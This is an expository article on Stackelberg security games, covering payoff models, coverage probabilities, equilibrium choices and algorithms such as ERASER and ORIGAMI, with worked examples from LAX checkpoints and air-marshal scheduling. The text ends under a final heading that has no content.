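# Security games with exponentially many defender strategies: the resource-allocation model and why efficiency is measured in the number of targets

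## The defender, the attacker and what each can do

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender spreads a limited number of guards over a set of targets worth protecting, and an attacker picks one target to hit. The model comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and security agencies took it up quickly. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues) dates the first deployment to 2007, when Los Angeles International Airport began randomising the checkpoints on its access roads. The US Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009, and the US Coast Guard adopted the approach for patrols in Boston, New York and other ports.

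None of these agencies has enough guards to protect every target all the time. If guards follow a fixed timetable, anyone who watches for a few weeks can learn where the gaps are. Spreading guards evenly at random is better but wasteful, because a car park then gets as much protection as a crowded terminal. Solving a security game gives the defender a probability for each possible placement of guards, based on what each target is worth to both sides. Finding these probabilities is hard mainly because the number of possible placements usually grows exponentially with the number of targets and guards.

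### Targets, payoffs and allocations

A target is anything the attacker may hit, such as a terminal, a flight or a ferry. There are n targets, and the attacker chooses one, t. The defender has k guards. A guard is any unit the defender can assign, such as a patrol, a canine team or an air marshal.

Four numbers describe each target i. If the attacker hits target i while a guard covers it, the defender gets r_i and the attacker gets ζ_i (zeta). If no guard covers it, the defender gets c_i and the attacker gets ρ_i (rho). Two inequalities hold at every target. The defender prefers to have covered whatever the attacker hits, so r_i > c_i, and the attacker prefers to find it bare, so ρ_i > ζ_i. These inequalities fix only the order of the payoffs, and r_i can still be a loss, as when police stop a bomber at the door and bystanders get hurt anyway. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the model with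 four targets and two guards:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered (r) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Defender, uncovered (c) | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Attacker, covered (ζ) | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Attacker, uncovered (ρ) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, describes the simplifications behind such numbers. Only the attacked target affects either side's payoff. One guard protects a target completely, so a second guard on the same target adds nothing, though Xu notes that imperfect guards are a straightforward extension. If the attacker may choose not to attack, the modeller adds a dummy target to represent that choice.

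A pure strategy of the defender is one feasible allocation of the guards. An allocation affects the payoffs only through the targets it covers, so it can be recorded as a list of n zeros and ones, with a one for each covered target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which one guard covers targets 1 and 4 and another covers target 2, so the list is (1, 1, 0, 1). E is the set of all lists that feasible allocations produce. If each of the two guards in the table above can stand at any one target, E contains every list with two ones. Practical rules can make E smaller or less regular. For example, an air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so some combinations of flights are impossible.

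A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the allocations in E. The defender draws one allocation from it each day and sends the guards out accordingly. The attacker's pure strategies are the n targets.

### Why coverage probabilities are enough

A mixed strategy may need an enormous number of probabilities, one for each allocation in E. Fortunately the payoffs depend on only n numbers, and the argument takes a few lines. Write e for an allocation in E and e_t for its entry at the attacked target, which is 1 if the allocation covers t and 0 if it does not. Against that single allocation the defender gets

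r_t · e_t + c_t · (1 − e_t),

where the zero or one works as a switch between the two payoffs. Now let the defender play each allocation e with probability p_e. The expected payoff is the average over all of E:

Σ p_e · [r_t · e_t + c_t · (1 − e_t)].

The numbers r_t and c_t are the same for every allocation, so they come out of the sum. The probabilities p_e add up to 1, so what remains is

r_t · (Σ p_e · e_t) + c_t · (1 − Σ p_e · e_t).

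The sum Σ p_e · e_t adds up the probabilities of exactly those allocations that cover t. It is therefore the chance that a guard covers t, the coverage probability x_t. The two expected payoffs become

defender: x_t · r_t + (1 − x_t) · c_t
attacker: x_t · ζ_t + (1 − x_t) · ρ_t.

If the attacker also randomises, each side's payoff is a weighted average of these expressions over the targets, and it still depends on the defender's lottery only through x_1 to x_n.

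Two different lotteries can thus be equivalent. Suppose the two guards cover targets 1 and 2 on a random half of days and targets 3 and 4 on the rest. Under another lottery, one guard chooses at random each day between targets 1 and 3, and the other independently chooses between 2 and 4. Each target has coverage 0.5 under both lotteries, so both players are indifferent between them. Which targets are guarded on the same days does not matter, because the attacker hits only one.

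The coverage polytope is the set of all coverage vectors that some mixed strategy over E produces, and these vectors are called implementable. A polytope is a flat-sided solid, possibly in many dimensions, and the corners of this one are the allocations in E. Mixing (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) evenly, for example, gives (0.5, 1, 0.5), which is halfway between them. The defender can choose one implementable vector of n numbers instead of a probability for every allocation, although it may be hard to tell which vectors are implementable.

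### Opposed interests and unrelated ones

A security game is zero-sum if each side's gain is the other's loss, so that r_i = −ζ_i and c_i = −ρ_i at every target. Xu's example is fare evasion on a metro system without ticket barriers. When an inspector catches an evader, the evader pays a fine to the operator. When nobody checks, the evader saves the ticket price and the operator loses that amount.

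Terrorism fits this pattern badly. Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) cite the risk analyst Vicki Bier's point that an attacker also cares about an attack's cost and propaganda value, which need not matter much to the defender. Games with such payoffs are general-sum, and the two sides' interests can even partly coincide. In one of the paper's examples, the defender gets 1 if the attacked target is target 1 and it is covered, and 0 if it is uncovered. For target 2, the defender gets 3 if it is covered and 2 if it is uncovered. The attacker gets 0 at target 1 if it is covered and 1 if it is uncovered, and 2 or 3 respectively at target 2. Both players therefore do better if the attacker switches from target 1 to target 2, whichever targets are guarded.

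### Which equilibrium fits

An equilibrium is a prediction of how both sides play, and security games use three kinds.

- **Minimax equilibrium.** This is the solution of a zero-sum game. The defender picks the implementable x whose worst payoff across the n targets is as high as possible, and the attacker holds the defender down to that value.
- **Nash equilibrium.** The two sides choose at the same time, and each one's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by switching alone.
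- **Strong Stackelberg equilibrium.** The defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker learns it and hits the target with the highest expected payoff. If several targets tie, the attacker hits the one that suits the defender best. The defender chooses the commitment with all this in mind.

All three give the same payoffs in zero-sum games, but the order of moves matters in general-sum games. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) show why with a small game in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

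| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays U because U gives the leader one more than D in either column. The follower can work this out and plays L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (U, L), where the leader gets 2.

If the leader can publicly commit to D, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. The leader does better still by committing to a random mix. If it plays U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51, the follower expects 0.49 from L and 0.51 from R, so it still chooses R, and the leader expects 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49. At 50/50 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses R. Commitment helps the leader by removing its freedom to switch back to U, which the follower would otherwise expect it to do.

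If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, commitment never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, because the leader can always commit to the Nash strategy. Whether a security agency is in the leader's position depends on what the attacker sees. The Stackelberg model suits an attacker who watches before striking and learns how often each target has a guard. The attacker need not know where the guards are on a given day, because the defender draws that day's allocation after the attacker has made a plan. Xu argues that the Nash model fits better where surveillance is limited or pointless, as with plainclothes police or with malware, which typically does not study a system's past behaviour.

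Korzhyk and colleagues add in the 2011 paper that the two models also differ in what the players must know. A Stackelberg defender must know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker needs only to observe the coverage. In the Nash model the attacker must know the defender's payoffs too, which is harder to believe. This is one reason deployed systems have favoured the Stackelberg version. The choice between the models matters less than it might, since in a large class of security games a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy.

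### When ties do not go the defender's way

It is somewhat odd to assume that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will pick the one the defender prefers. In the small game above, a follower who answers the 50/50 commitment with L leaves the leader with 1.5 instead of 3.5. Such ties are routine in security games. As long as one target is more attractive to the attacker than the rest, the defender can usually gain by moving coverage to it, so the defender tends to stop only when several targets are equally attractive.

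The four-target game shows this. Its strong Stackelberg equilibrium has coverage of about 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, which makes the attacker's expected payoff zero at all four targets. The defender's expected payoff still depends on which target is attacked, and is −0.5 at target 1 but about −4.67 at target 4. The defender's equilibrium payoff is −0.5.

The usual defence of the tie-breaking rule is that the defender can break the tie. If the defender takes 0.01 of coverage from target 1 and shares it among the other three, target 1 becomes worth 0.02 to the attacker and the others slightly less than zero. A self-interested attacker then chooses target 1, and the defender gets −0.51. Smaller shifts bring the defender's payoff as close to −0.5 as desired. On this view the rule is a mathematical convenience, because without it the defender could always find a slightly better strategy and would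 have no best one.

That works when the defender can lower the coverage of one target without lowering that of any other. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, point out that this is often impossible when guards follow schedules, where one guard covers a fixed group of targets together. In one of their examples, a single guard can either cover targets 1, 2 and 3 in one tour or stand at target 4.

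| Target | r | c | ζ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

Let q be the probability that the defender chooses the tour. Targets 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1 − 2q, 2 − 4q and 3 − 6q to the attacker. At q = 0.5 all three are worth zero and target 4 is worth −2. This is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender's payoff is 50.

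No commitment by the defender can make target 2 the attacker's sole favourite. If q drops a little below 0.5, target 3 becomes the most attractive, and if q rises a little above 0.5, target 1 does. In both cases the defender ends up with roughly 0. Setting q just above 9/14 instead makes target 4 the attacker's clear favourite and earns the defender about 8.8. Guo and colleagues call the best outcome that a defender can bring about in this way an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium.

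They also prove that the standard and inducible equilibria agree if a guard on a schedule may always skip some of its targets and the attacked target has some coverage to begin with, because the defender can then lower that target's coverage alone. Guards who each stand at a single target meet the skipping condition, but air marshals on connecting flights do not. In random test games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards, the standard equilibrium overstated the payoff the defender could secure in 18 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. In 4 to 14 per cent, a different strategy would have guaranteed more. Both payoffs and schedules were random, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens at real ports or airlines, but they do show that the problem is not a rare accident. Computing the inducible equilibrium took almost the same time as computing the standard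 one.

*Pure or Unstable*, a June 2026 preprint by Bulinski, White and Nguyen, raises a different worry: a Stackelberg equilibrium can be unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The paper proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The two-by-two game shows why. The best mixture lies exactly where the follower is indifferent between two responses, and the leader's payoff would be the same under both only by coincidence.

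This does not refute the usual defence, because for almost all payoff tables the leader can still come as close as desired to the promised value by moving slightly away from the point where the attacker is indifferent. But a small shift protects only against small mistakes by the attacker. In the four-target game after the 0.01 shift, an attacker who misjudges the payoffs by 0.07 may choose target 4, and the defender then gets −4.64 instead of −0.51. A larger shift protects against larger mistakes but gives up more of the promised value.

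It is less clear how far the theorem applies to security games. It concerns tables whose cells vary independently, whereas a security game repeats the same 4n numbers across a huge table. Zero-sum games do not have this problem, because any two responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. For general-sum games with rigid schedules, the case against relying on the standard equilibrium value looks strong, and it rests more on Guo and colleagues' examples than on the newer theorem.

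### What it takes to compute an answer

Most methods for solving these games use **linear programs**. A linear program is the problem of choosing numbers that make a weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within given limits. The defender can solve the Stackelberg problem with n linear programs, one for each target. The program for target t finds an implementable coverage vector x that maximises the defender's payoff at t, on the condition that no other target is worth more to the attacker than t. It is linear because both players' payoffs are weighted sums of the coverage probabilities. The defender solves all n programs and uses the solution with the highest payoff. In the four-target game, the program for target 1 gives −0.5, and the other three give less.

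An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For security games, that size is the number of targets, n, together with the number of digits in the payoffs. With 100 targets, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to run. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, traces the proof that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time to Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method.

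That method needs more arithmetic operations when the payoffs have more digits. Korzhyk and colleagues noted in 2010 that nobody knew whether linear programs, and hence their security games, could be solved without this dependence. Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI found an algorithm without it, called "strongly polynomial", in November 2026. Security games that reduce to linear programs of modest size can therefore be solved without this dependence too.

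**NP-hardness** is the standard evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for a problem. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, such as whether a given timetable avoids all clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971. In November 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) still listed it in *Another Step Towards Optiland* among the problems that AI had not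 solved.

However, an NP-hard problem need not take the full 2ⁿ steps. Translations usually start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables. For decades many theorists assumed that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI disproved this in October 2026 with an algorithm described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any true exponential but much faster than any polynomial. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and many instances that arise in practice are far easier.

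By this measure, commitment has an advantage that does not depend on surveillance. In a two-player game written out as a full table (its normal form), finding the leader's best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, while finding the best Stackelberg commitment takes time polynomial in the size of the table. However, the table of a security game has a row for every allocation in E.

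## Airport checkpoints: identical guards who can protect any target

Los Angeles International Airport is a good first case for the model because any police team there can take any post. Milind Tambe, who helped build the airport's scheduling system, describes the two original problems in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. The police had too few officers to run checkpoints at all times on all six roads into the airport, and too few canine teams to patrol all eight terminals.

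The old checkpoint schedules were easy to learn. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police used a rotation with some random changes, but no checkpoint ever stayed on the same road two days running. This rule helps an attacker even if every road gets equal coverage. Suppose one checkpoint moves at random among five roads and never stays on the same road two days running. Each road has coverage 0.2, yet anyone who sees today's checkpoint knows one road that will be clear tomorrow. The police therefore need to draw each day's checkpoint locations at random, independently of the day before. James Butts, who headed law enforcement at the city's airports, said in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months.

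### Listing every allocation

In August 2007 the airport police began to schedule checkpoints with ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a program that solves a Stackelberg game and then draws a schedule from the solution. They began scheduling canine patrols with it in November. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes the first version, which represented the full game as a table. The table had one row for each combination of posts the police could fill and one column for each place the attacker could choose, plus a column for not attacking.

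A small example has three roads, A, B and C, and two checkpoints, so the rows are the pairs AB, AC and BC. If A and B lead to valuable targets and C does not, the solution might give these rows probabilities of 70, 15 and 15 per cent. Roads A and B then each have coverage 0.85 and road C has 0.30, which adds up to 2, the number of checkpoints. Officers could override ARMOR by forcing or forbidding a checkpoint. If they forbid one on C, AB gets all the probability, and a watchful attacker will soon notice that C is always open. ARMOR therefore warned users when an override went strongly against the computed probabilities, but they could still go ahead.

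The police did not know what kind of attacker to expect, so the model allowed for several types, each with its own payoffs. For instance, there might be a 20 per cent chance of a well-financed group and an 80 per cent chance of an amateur. An older method, Multiple-LPs, merges the types into one attacker whose strategy lists what each type would do. With eight choices for each of four types, that makes 8⁴ = 4,096 columns, and the method solves a linear program for each. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), keeps a separate table for each type, which avoids this growth. On a week of real canine data, DOBSS solved the problem with four types within 80 seconds, while Multiple-LPs could solve it with at most two types within the 20-minute limit.

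The largest table for a single type of attacker came from the canine patrols and had 784 rows and 8 columns. Each row probably combined a morning placement of six teams with an evening one, as in the example schedule that Jain and colleagues show. Six teams can occupy eight terminals in 28 ways, and 28 × 28 = 784. This assumes eight terminals, as the later papers do, whereas Pita and colleagues count seven terminals plus the option of not attacking.

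ARMOR's schedules did much better in simulation than uniform ones, which give every placement the same probability. With one Friday's payoffs, six canine teams placed uniformly earned the defender −1.47, while three placed by ARMOR earned 1.37 and six earned 4.50. The test used the same payoffs and attacker model that ARMOR had optimised against, so ARMOR could not have done worse with equal numbers of teams. The size of its advantage is the useful finding, and it was worth more than three extra canine teams.

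Evidence from the field is weaker. Checkpoints turned up 4 drug-related offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, but Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints also changed over that time. No one could run a controlled trial, because that would require holding attackers, travellers and world politics constant for months.

### How fast the list grows

A list of every placement works for 784 rows. With n targets and k identical guards, at most one to a target, the number of ways to use all the guards is

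n! / (k! · (n − k)!),

which mathematicians read as "n choose k". Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, wanted to schedule air marshals on thousands of flights, and they point out that 100 targets and 10 guards already give 1.7 × 10¹³ allocations. At eight bytes per number, the payoffs of the two players in that table would fill about 28 petabytes. The table below sets the count of allocations beside the size of the compact model that the paper proposes instead.

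| Targets (n) | Guards (k) | Allocations | Numbers in the compact model (5n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 15,504 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 500 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 5 × 10⁶¹ | 15,000 |

The paper gives the count in the last row as "roughly 10⁶⁰". The formula gives about fifty times as many, but the difference doesn't matter in practice because no computer could store either number of rows.

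### The compact model

The compact model keeps the four payoffs r_i, c_i, ζ_i and ρ_i for each target, 4n numbers in all, and replaces the probabilities of allocations with n coverage probabilities. These have to obey only two rules:

0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 for every target i
x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n ≤ k.

Any lottery over allocations obeys both rules, because each allocation covers at most k targets and so the average does too. It is harder to tell whether every vector that obeys them comes from some lottery. If not, the model would allow coverage that the police could not deliver.

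Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that for any coverage probabilities that satisfy the two rules, some lottery over allocations produces them. The proof uses the corners of the region that the rules define. Every point in the region is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that add up to 1. If every corner is a list of zeros and ones, then every corner is an allocation, and the weights can serve as the lottery's probabilities.

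The remaining step is to show that a corner cannot contain a fraction. By definition, a corner never lies halfway between two other points of the region.

If a vector has two fractional entries, shifting the same tiny amount of coverage between them in either direction leaves the total unchanged, so both resulting vectors obey the rules. The original vector lies halfway between them. With k = 2, for example, (0.5, 0.5, 1) is halfway between (0.6, 0.4, 1) and (0.4, 0.6, 1).

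Now suppose a vector has exactly one fractional entry. Its total is not a whole number, so it must be less than k, which is. That leaves room to raise the entry slightly as well as lower it, so the vector again lies halfway between two others. Every corner therefore consists of zeros and ones, with at most k ones.

The argument holds only if every guard can protect any target. When guards can cover only certain targets or must follow tours, a coverage vector can satisfy similar constraints and still be impossible to implement.

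### Four targets and two guards

For example, in a small zero-sum game, a defender has two guards and four targets. The defender loses 12, 6, 4 or 3, depending on which target is attacked, and nothing if that target is covered.

The expected loss at a target is its uncovered loss times the chance that no guard is there. The defender wants the largest of the four expected losses to be as small as possible, and can achieve this by making them all equal. If the common value is v, then 12(1 − x_1) = v, so x_1 = 1 − v/12, and likewise for the others:

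x_1 = 1 − v/12, x_2 = 1 − v/6, x_3 = 1 − v/4, x_4 = 1 − v/3.

The four must add up to 2. Their sum is 4 − v(1/12 + 1/6 + 1/4 + 1/3) = 4 − (10/12)v, which equals 2 when v = 2.4. Putting this back gives

x = (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2).

No other choice does better, because the defender would have to raise the coverage of all four targets to push every expected loss below 2.4, and the guards are already fully used.

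The attacker can also guarantee an expected loss of 2.4 by attacking the targets with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each uncovered target then contributes 1.2 to this loss (0.1 × 12, 0.2 × 6 and so on), and two guards always leave two targets uncovered. The attacker strikes the least valuable target most often because the guards usually leave it uncovered.

Simpler plans lead to larger losses. If the guards protect targets 1 and 2 every day, the attacker will choose target 3, for a loss of 4. If they cover all four targets equally, with probability 0.5 each, an attack on target 1 causes an expected loss of 6.

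The police still need actual placements. A lottery that gives the right coverage is:

| Targets guarded | Probability | Adds to x_1 | Adds to x_2 | Adds to x_3 | Adds to x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | 0.4 | |
| 2 and 4 | 0.2 | | 0.2 | | 0.2 |
| **Coverage** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This game has only six possible pairs, so trial and error would find such a lottery. For larger games, Kiekintveld and colleagues suggest a linear program with a variable for each allocation, but the number of variables then grows exponentially, which the compact model avoids.

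An easier method works when the guards are identical. It lays the coverage probabilities end to end as intervals on a line, draws one random number u between 0 and 1, and guards the targets whose intervals contain u and u + 1. In the example, target 1 occupies the interval from 0 to 0.8, target 2 from 0.8 to 1.4, target 3 from 1.4 to 1.8, and target 4 from 1.8 to 2. The guards protect targets 1 and 2 if u is below 0.4, targets 1 and 3 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and targets 2 and 4 if it is above 0.8. This reproduces the lottery in the table.

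With k guards, the marks fall at u, u + 1, ..., u + k − 1. No stretch is longer than 1, so no target gets two guards. When the coverage adds up to k, the method uses at most n different allocations, however many exist.

### ERASER

Equalising losses by hand works in a small zero-sum game. For general payoffs, the 2009 paper offers ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of SEcurity Resources), an integer program. This is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Here there is one such variable for each target, a_t, which is 1 if the attacker hits target t and 0 if not. Two more variables stand for the defender's payoff, d, and the attacker's best payoff, v. Z is a constant much larger than any payoff. The program maximises d subject to the two coverage rules above and the following:

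a_t is 0 or 1, and the a_t add up to 1
d − [x_t · r_t + (1 − x_t) · c_t] ≤ (1 − a_t) · Z
0 ≤ v − [x_t · ζ_t + (1 − x_t) · ρ_t] ≤ (1 − a_t) · Z.

The last two lines hold for every target t, and Z switches their upper limits on and off. At the attacked target, a_t is 1 and the right-hand sides become 0. The second line then caps d at the defender's expected payoff there, and since the program maximizes d, the two end up equal. The third line forces v to equal the attacker's expected payoff at that target. At every other target, the right-hand sides are so large that the upper limits have no effect. The left half of the third line still applies, so no target can be worth more than v to the attacker. The attacked target is therefore a best response for the attacker. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the program picks the one with the highest d, which is the tie-breaking rule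 of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

Integer programs can be very hard, since n yes-or-no variables allow 2ⁿ combinations. This one allows only n, because exactly one a_t can be 1. Trying each in turn gives the n linear programs described earlier, each with about n variables, so the defender can always solve this game in polynomial time. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) describes ERASER as the first efficient algorithm for finding a Stackelberg equilibrium against an attacker who hits a single target.

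### ORIGAMI

The paper's second algorithm, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference), needs no optimisation software. It works with the attack set, which is the set of targets that tie for the attacker's best choice. Coverage outside this set is wasted, since the attacker was not going there anyway. Adding a target to the set cannot hurt the defender if ties go the defender's way. And if the attacker's best payoff is to be v, any target with ρ_t above v needs coverage of at least

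(ρ_t − v) / (ρ_t − ζ_t).

ORIGAMI sorts the targets by ρ_t and lowers v step by step. At each step it brings v down to the value of the next target on the list, and adds just enough coverage to keep all the earlier ones tied. In the four-target example it runs as follows:

| Attacker's best payoff (v) | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 | Guards used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
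| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

By the fourth row, all the targets are in the set and half a guard is left to assign. ORIGAMI divides it among the targets in proportion to 1/(ρ_t − ζ_t), which keeps them tied, and v falls by another 0.6.

The procedure can also stop because some target reaches coverage 1. The Los Angeles researchers noted that even a captured attacker may gain from publicity. Suppose an attack on target 1 is worth 5 to the attacker even when a guard is there. ORIGAMI then stops at v = 5, with target 1 always covered and target 2 covered one time in six. This coverage uses about 1.17 guards, and the remaining guards cannot lower the attacker's best payoff.

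This procedure does not use the defender's payoffs, although the game need not be zero-sum. To see why it does not need them, suppose that ORIGAMI has used up all the guards and that some other coverage vector would earn the defender more from an attack on target t in the set. Since r_t > c_t, target t would need more coverage, so another target in the set would have to lose some. That target would then be worth more than v to the attacker, who would attack it instead of t. The attacker would not choose a target outside the set either, because those targets are worth less than v even when unguarded.

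When guards are identical and can protect any target, an agency can misjudge its own losses and still compute the right coverage, as long as it is right that a covered attack is better for it than an uncovered one. An error about the attacker's payoffs, however, directly changes the computed coverage.

ORIGAMI takes at most n steps and updates at most n targets in each, so its running time grows with n². Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, found faster methods. They start from the case where a covered target is worth nothing to the attacker and no target needs a permanent guard. If m targets end up with some coverage, the attacker's best payoff is

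v = (m − k) / (sum of 1/ρ_t over those m targets).

In the example this gives (4 − 2) / (10/12) = 2.4 directly. The algorithm must still find which m targets belong in the sum. It tries the median ρ_t as a cut-off and checks whether that covers too many targets or too few. Either result determines whether half the targets belong in the sum, so the next round handles only n/2 targets, the one after that n/4, and the total work is proportional to n. For general payoffs, the method takes time proportional to n · log n, about what it takes to sort the targets.

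### The 2009 experiments

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested their algorithms against DOBSS, which needs the full list of allocations. All the methods find an optimal commitment, so the tests compare only time and memory. The researchers used one machine with 2 gigabytes of memory and averaged each result over 20 games unless they stated otherwise. For the random games, they drew whole-number payoffs, with r and ρ between 0 and 100 and c and ζ between −100 and 0.

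The first test had 5 guards and up to 20 targets. With 20 targets, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. The table at that size has 15,504 rows, but DOBSS uses a variable for every cell, about 310,000 in all. As the number of targets grew, ERASER's time hardly changed, while DOBSS's time and memory use both grew exponentially, and memory ran out first.

A later test by Jain and colleagues kept the number of targets at 15 and raised the number of guards from 1 to 7. With five guards, DOBSS took 11.74 seconds, Multiple-LPs took 3.06 seconds, and ERASER-C, an extension of ERASER for guards who cover several targets on one tour, took 0.044 seconds. As guards were added, ERASER-C's running time stayed flat while the other two rose steeply.

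The compact model helps less when the defender is unsure which type of attacker it faces. With 10 targets, one guard and four attacker types, ERASER-C took 0.244 seconds, DOBSS 0.524 and Multiple-LPs 5,138. ERASER-C and DOBSS slowed at a similar rate as Jain and colleagues added types. Pita and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best commitment against several attacker types is NP-hard, so the polynomial running time described above applies only to the game with one type.

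The next tests used games far too large for DOBSS to load. With 3,000 targets and 25 guards, ERASER took 13.30 minutes and ORIGAMI finished in seconds. Further tests compared ORIGAMI with a version of it written as an integer program, on games of up to 40,000 targets and 1,000 guards, and plain ORIGAMI was faster at the largest sizes. In a single run with 1,000,000 targets and 10,000 guards, ORIGAMI took 1.51 hours. One run is little evidence of typical times, but it shows that the method can handle a game of that size.

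The last experiment used one real airport case, with 6 canine teams and 8 terminals, and two air marshal cases. The air marshal cases combined a week of public flight information with invented payoffs and staffing, because the real values are secret. Each running time is an average over 20 runs of the same game.

| Case | Defender's allocations | DOBSS | Compact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport canine teams | 784 | 0.94 s | 0.23 s (ERASER) |
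| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 s | 0.09 s (ERASER-C) |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 | ran out of memory after 435.6 s | 1.57 s (ERASER-C) |

For the airport, listing every allocation was good enough, since both methods finished in under a second. The compact model mattered for the air marshals, because their larger case was too big for DOBSS even though it covered only some of the airports the service has to consider.

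## Why running time is counted in targets and not in strategies

ERASER and ORIGAMI are fast because two short rules describe everything that identical guards can do. There may be no such short list of rules for guards who fly tours or follow patrol routes, so algorithms for them need a more general test of efficiency. Xu requires the running time to be polynomial in n, the number of targets, and not merely in the number of allocations in E. E can be so large that an algorithm meeting this requirement has time to examine only a tiny fraction of it.

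### One linear program for each target

The standard way to compute a Stackelberg commitment is the Multiple-LPs method from Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's 2006 paper *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. The Los Angeles researchers compared this method with DOBSS. It works on any two-player game written out as a table. The follower moves second and has no need to randomise, so the leader can go through the follower's options one at a time.

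For a security game, write U(e, t) for the defender's payoff when the allocation is e and the attacker hits t, and V(e, t) for the attacker's payoff. The program for target t chooses the probabilities p_e to

maximise Σ p_e · U(e, t)
subject to Σ p_e · V(e, t) ≥ Σ p_e · V(e, i) for every other target i
Σ p_e = 1, and p_e ≥ 0 for every e in E.

The second line ensures that t is a best response for the attacker. As before, the defender keeps the best of the n solutions.

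The two-by-two game from the first section needs two programs, one for each of the follower's actions, L and R. Let p be the probability that the leader plays U. The program for L maximises 2p + (1 − p) subject to p ≥ 1 − p, and its best solution is p = 1, which gives the leader 2. The program for R maximises 4p + 3(1 − p) subject to 1 − p ≥ p, and its best solution is p = 0.5, which gives the leader the 3.5 found earlier.

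The method takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but this is little help in a security game because each program has a variable for every allocation. With 100 targets and 10 guards, there are 100 programs with 1.7 × 10¹³ variables each. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* that the method therefore scales badly in most security games. Kroer (2022) adds in *Lecture Note 16* that the number of allocations grows similarly fast when each guard covers two targets, as an air marshal does on a return trip.

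Merging the programs does not help with large games. Conitzer and Korzhyk showed in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* that a single linear program can replace all n of them. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, tested it on games with 50 strategies for each player, and it was faster than the separate programs in all but one of the families he tried. But the merged program has a variable for every cell of the table, n times as many as each separate program, and his first trials on larger games suggested that it scaled no better.

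### A short question with a short answer

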